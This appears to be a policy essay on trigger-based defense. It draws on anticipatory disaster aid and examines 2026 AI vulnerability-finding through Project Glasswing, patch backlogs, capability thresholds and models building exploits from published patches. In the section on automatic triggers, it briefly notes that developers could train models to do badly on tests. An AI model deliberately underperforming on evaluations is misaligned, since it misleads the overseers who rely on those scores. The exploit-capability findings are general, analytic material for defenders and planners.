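Disaster relief agencies have tested agreeing on the response and the money beforehand. In 2020, the United Nations' emergency fund and several aid agencies prepared a plan with two triggers for floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The agencies would get ready after a forecast of flooding about ten days ahead, and release the aid after a more precise forecast about five days ahead. Both triggers were met in July, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to some 23,000 households, many of them before the flood reached its peak.

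Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) evaluated the payments in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*. Households that received the money were 36 percent less likely than similar households without it to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, had lost fewer assets and had taken on less expensive debt. The agencies did not choose recipients at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. The evaluation also mainly compared cash with no cash, so it is better evidence that the aid helped than that it helped because it was automatic.

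Somalia had warnings but no such arrangement. *When early warning is not enough* (Hillbruner and Moloney, 2012) describes how food-security analysts began warning of a crisis in the second half of 2010 and raised the possibility of famine in March 2011. Donors gave little until the United Nations declared a famine on 20 July, and then gave generously. Checchi and Robinson (2013) later estimated that there were about 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012. The death rate was highest from May to October 2011, so it had been near its peak for two months when the UN declared the famine.

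The declaration triggered action, but very late, since its criteria include a death rate of at least 2 people per 10,000 per day. Donors were in effect waiting for a performance signpost, which is convincing because the harm has already begun.

Better forecasts would not have removed every obstacle to aid. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia and restricted aid agencies, and aid that reached the group could bring penalties under American law. The World Food Programme had already left most of the south in early 2010. An automatic payment would have required agencies able to deliver it and legal permission to do so, which would have taken months to arrange.

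Two features of the Bangladesh plan are hard to copy in AI defense. River forecasters can check their predictions against many past floods, while nobody has a comparable record for AI-enabled attacks. A false alarm also costs little when the response is a small payment to poor families, who benefit even if the river stays low. Few AI defenses are as harmless if the threat doesn't appear, although an early round of software repairs comes close.

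### Automatic triggers and discretion

An automatic trigger saves time and makes denial harder. Time matters a great deal if the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, because that length grows by about 21 percent each month that a committee spends deciding. But an automatic rule works only as well as its signpost. A test can become too easy, a developer can train its models to do badly on it, or the danger can be one that the rule does not cover.

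*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues that open-ended standards may be better than precise triggers. A precise trigger might be a score of 80 percent on a certain biology test, while an open-ended standard might require a ministry to act when AI models "materially increase" the risk of a biological attack. The standard would still apply if the test became outdated or attackers found a method the test's designers had not considered, and it would be harder to satisfy on paper while ignoring its purpose.

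Anthropic's experience supports this argument in part. Its thresholds looked more precise than they were, and it now considers detailed rules for distant capability levels too rigid. But an open-ended standard gives anyone who doesn't want to act even more room to delay. A ministry could debate for a year whether an increase in risk was "material", and no one could prove it had violated the standard. In Somalia, donors with full discretion waited for a famine before acting. Standards work best when someone outside the responsible body, such as a court or an auditor, can enforce them, but a court ruling would usually come too late to help against a fast-moving threat.

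A trigger can start some stages of a measure automatically and leave others to a decision. Preparation is cheap, so it should start automatically. Officials should still decide whether to order a vaccine for millions of people, because a mistake is expensive and the evidence will need interpretation. For measures in between, planners can have the trigger start the measure after a fixed number of days unless a named official stops it and publishes the reasons. This keeps human judgment, but the measure goes ahead if officials do nothing.

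An open-ended standard can then be a second way to start the same measure. The authority would act if the signpost reached the trigger or if its scientific advisers judged that the danger had arisen in another way.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to write parts of the companies' voluntary policies into law. Williams and Freund note that these policies were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU also has a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

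| Rules | Main duties on developers | What public authorities do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Regularly summarize catastrophic risks from internal use of models. | The state's emergency office collects the reports and publishes an anonymized summary each year. The attorney general can seek fines. |
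| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework. Report safety incidents within 72 hours. | A state office receives the reports, and the attorney general can seek fines. |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Define levels of risk in advance. Continue with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Report serious incidents. | The European Commission's AI Office reviews compliance. |

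The EU code comes closest to Karnofsky's design, because a company that signs it promises not to go ahead with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, although the company still defines "acceptable". Under California's law, developers can face penalties for breaking their own published frameworks, which makes promises in those frameworks more credible but also gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

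None of these rules triggers a public defense. If a developer told California's emergency office that its model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the law would not require anyone to buy masks, expand disease surveillance or warn hospitals. Officials could choose to take these steps, but they would first have to find the money and the authority. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 also deals with the companies' own conduct, including internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

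Amodei's proposals would add duties on developers too. He suggests that a federal center could decide when a pause in training is warranted. This would move the decision from companies to a public body, but hospitals and health ministries would still have no triggers of their own. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. A state could then require a public response to the reports it already receives. For example, it could require its health department to check mask stocks within 30 days of a report of a dangerous biological capability, and to release a reserve fund if stocks were too low.

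### A checklist before relying on a trigger

An authority can check six things before it postpones a measure. The table applies them, with invented details, to the hospitals in the first section, which would start building an emergency patch team once attacks typically began within 60 days of a flaw's publication.

| Requirement | What the hospitals would write down |
|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of security starts the hiring, and a named deputy does so if that person is absent. |
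| Independent measurement | The national cybersecurity agency calculates the interval every month and publishes it. |
| Money set aside | A reserve covers the team's first year, and the hospitals can't spend it on anything else. |
| Powers in place | The team already has permission to take machines offline for urgent repairs. |
| Review date | The hospitals re-examine the trigger and the six-month lead time every three months. |
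| Published reasons for any override | Hiring starts after 14 days unless the chief executive stops it and explains why in public. |

The scheduled review also needs a safeguard. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, which is reasonable for a fast-moving technology, but each revision was also a chance to loosen a threshold that had become inconvenient. The hospitals could let a review tighten the trigger immediately but delay any loosening for three months. They could publish the cybersecurity agency's written opinion alongside the proposed change. If the interval fell to 60 days during those three months, the old trigger would still apply.

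An override should also expire. If the chief executive stops the hiring because one month's figures look unreliable, the override could lapse when the agency publishes the next month's. Hiring would then begin unless the interval had risen above 60 days again or the chief executive published a new reason. The hospitals should keep the reasons for each override and compare them with what happened later. A series of overrides that all proved mistaken would show that the 14-day default allows too much delay.

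## The Mythos model in 2026 as a test of trigger-based defense

No government appears to have published a trigger for defending against a model like Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. Software makers still moved quickly from routine updating, a generic defense, to a campaign against thousands of specific flaws. Their results and the dates when other models caught up make it possible to estimate how much time a trigger would have given them.

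### Events from April to June

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organizations responsible for important software so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The 12 named launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, and roughly 40 other organizations got access for defensive work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the program later added about 150 organizations in over 15 countries.

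Independent tests supported Anthropic's caution. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The US government's response was less steady. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and that officials then showed interest in tighter controls. In early June, a White House executive order set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

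The scope of the ban is uncertain, because Cyber Security News describes export controls that suspended access only for foreign entities. Either version would probably have taken the model away from some defenders while attackers still had nothing comparable. A government that had agreed beforehand how to respond to such a model might still have chosen badly, but it would have had less reason to change course twice in a month.

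### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in Firefox through 2025, and fixed 423 in April 2026.

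These companies could repair their own code. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws it rated as serious. Security researchers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of these by May. They found 91 percent were real and 62 percent were both real and serious.

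Anthropic then had to report the flaws to the maintainers. The table shows how many it had reported and how many the maintainers had patched. The May count for flaws of every severity comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November count comes from the current version of that dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Flaws counted | Reported | Patched | Share patched |
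|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | Serious only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 22 May 2026 | All severities | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | All severities | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low numbers. Maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some had probably released patches without announcing them, so the count was too low. The reports were also adding work for maintainers who already had too much, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

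The November figures make the first explanation look weak, because by then the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39 percent of them. Some of the rest may have been patched without an announcement, but the shortage of people is probably the main reason for the gap. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and learned of about 100 patches a month. At 100 patches a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, although they may reasonably decide that many of the flaws are too minor to fix.

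Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Planners shouldn't use this figure as the lead time for open-source software, because Anthropic calculated it presumably too early to include most of the slow repairs.

### Doubts about the figures

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that he welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

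Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It publishes a cryptographic hash of each flaw's details, so outsiders can later check that the details match the original record. This makes it harder to invent findings afterward, but it doesn't show whether the flaws matter. No one outside the program has been able to check the figure of 10,000.

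Schneier's second objection is harder to settle. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had two Firefox versions earlier with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. But in the account that Willison quotes, Mozilla attributed its progress partly to better techniques for directing the models. Anthropic itself says that publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. AISI's tests show that Mythos Preview was better than other models at carrying out attacks, which is a different skill from finding flaws.

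In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger when the project was almost five months old. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but its ledger listed only 202. The model also seemed to overrate severity. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent as serious.

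Garrity also doubted Anthropic's statement that about 91 percent of its checked findings were real. The company had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the 202 that the ledger listed as fixed. This argument is weaker, because the withdrawn findings made up 9 percent of the 2,736 in the ledger, which is about the error rate Anthropic had given.

These problems make the figures a poor measure of how much danger the campaign removed. Even so, AI now discovers flaws much faster than people repair them, which is the most important finding for planners. Anthropic, Schneier and Garrity agree that few of the reported flaws have been patched.

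### A switch without a written trigger

The signpost in this case was Anthropic's own assessment of an unreleased model. Fasano and colleagues describe the limited release as a choice the company made because it expected the model's skills to spread, and they mention no threshold that required it. Because Anthropic noticed the capability, decided how to respond and supplied the tool itself, there was almost no delay between the warning and the start of work.

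The people who would have to write the open-source patches had not agreed to any of this. Planning backward from the finished defense would have shown that they were the bottleneck. Anthropic initially offered $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations, which was mostly help with using the model. Money to pay maintainers would have been at least as useful. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a later, gradual shift in the company's support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

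Companies that patched their own code had no such bottleneck. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as the open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, without relying on volunteers or a formal reporting process.

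The patch campaign supplemented generic defenses. Anthropic still urged organizations to use two-step login, secure default settings and detailed logs, because these help even when a particular patch arrives too late. Patches will often be late, since thousands of known flaws are still open.

Layers of generic defense also make each flaw less useful to an attacker. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that several of the flaws would let an attacker escape the compartment where Firefox runs a website's code, but only after using another flaw to take over that compartment. Willison adds that Firefox's existing protections blocked many of the model's attempts. After running its own tests, AISI gave advice similar to Anthropic's. The tests showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but they did not show whether it could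 defeat well-defended ones.

### Two triggers in hindsight

AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network makes it possible to compare an early trigger with a late one. An authority could have planned to start its patch campaign when a leading model first completed half of the steps on average, or when one first completed the whole attack at least once in ten attempts. In both cases, the deadline is the day attackers can download a model that can complete the attack.

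The scores for leading models come from AISI, which dates Claude Opus 4.6 to February 2026 in its study of open-weight models. The scores for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, come from UK AISI and CAISI. The table dates Kimi K3 to 27 July, the deadline its developer set for publishing the parameters.

| Trigger | First leading model | First open-weight model | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the steps on average | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (16 steps) | Kimi K3, July 2026 (17 steps) | 5–6 months |
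| The whole attack at least once in ten attempts | Mythos Preview, April 2026 (3 of 10) | Kimi K3, July 2026 (1 of 10) | About 3.5 months |

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to reach either level, so the last column also shows how much warning each trigger would have given. The early trigger would have added about two months of warning.

An authority that took three months to notice the result and decide would have had two to three months left with the early trigger, but only about three weeks with the late one. Three weeks might be just enough for well-prepared software makers. Neither trigger would have been early enough for hospitals that need six months to build an emergency patch team. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, completed about a third of the steps eight months before the deadline, but even a trigger set at that level would have left these hospitals a month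 short.

However, defenders who started in February would not yet have had Mythos Preview, and Mozilla's experience suggests they would have found far fewer flaws with Opus 4.6. The early trigger would therefore have been better for preparation, such as listing critical systems and paying maintainers to be available. The late trigger would have been better for the campaign itself, provided the authority could decide within days.

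The deadline is also debatable, because Kimi K3 completed the attack only once and could not build a complete attack on Chrome's software. An authority more concerned about attacks on Chrome could use GLM-5.3 as the deadline instead. Axios reported the announcement of GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and Z.ai published the model's parameters two weeks later. Both triggers would then have given about a month more.

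This backtest covers one simulated attack and uses triggers chosen after the results were known. The steps vary in difficulty, so a model that completes half of them may be much less or much more than halfway to a successful attack. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck. Scores can also change without a new model. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, up from three.

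The wording of a trigger also matters. If the authority had waited for a model that completed all 32 steps on average, it would still have been waiting in late July, when the best American models averaged 28.5. By then an open-weight model had completed the attack at least once.

### From a published fix to a working attack

A patch campaign also creates risk, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. By the spring of 2026, Mythos was already good at turning patches into attacks. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), researchers gave it patches for 21 flaws in the core of Windows. It produced its first demonstration attack within 31 minutes and eventually built eight distinct attacks. The slowest took 5.7 hours. It also built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox patches.

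By October, an open-weight model could do something similar. In the experiment by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, starting from fixes that had not yet reached users. It built a webpage that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened it. The researchers allowed it up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

Firefox now releases updates every week. If an attacker needs two days after one release to build an attack, they have about five days to use it before the next, and longer against users who put off installing that update. Mozilla can shorten this period by keeping fixes private until they are ready to deliver, as Ament and colleagues recommend.

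The experiment has limits. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, and about as much on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. The attacks on the newest versions of Firefox also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The result therefore shows how little time defenders may have after a fix appears, but not how often criminals attack this way. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

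### Why this was an easy case

Leicht and Phillips-Robins regard Mythos as a fairly easy case, because defenders can patch software within weeks but need much longer to build biological defenses. The three and a half months between Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 would have covered only about a third of the American DNA-screening program's 340-day schedule.

The nature of the threat also helped. A model that finds flaws for attackers can find the same flaws for defenders, so the model itself supplied much of the defense. By contrast, a model that could guide someone through producing a pathogen might help researchers design a vaccine, but it couldn't manufacture the doses or stockpile masks.

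Even for software, nobody knows how many attacks Glasswing prevented. Attackers might never have found many of the flaws that defenders patched, and they may still find some of the thousands that remain. The case also provides little evidence about whether a government would act once a trigger was reached, since none had promised to do so at a particular level of capability.

Defenders' preparation time also depended on which company reached this level first. If Z.ai had done so before Anthropic and published its model as quickly as it published GLM-5.3, defenders would have had two weeks instead of several months, and only selected security partners would have had early access.
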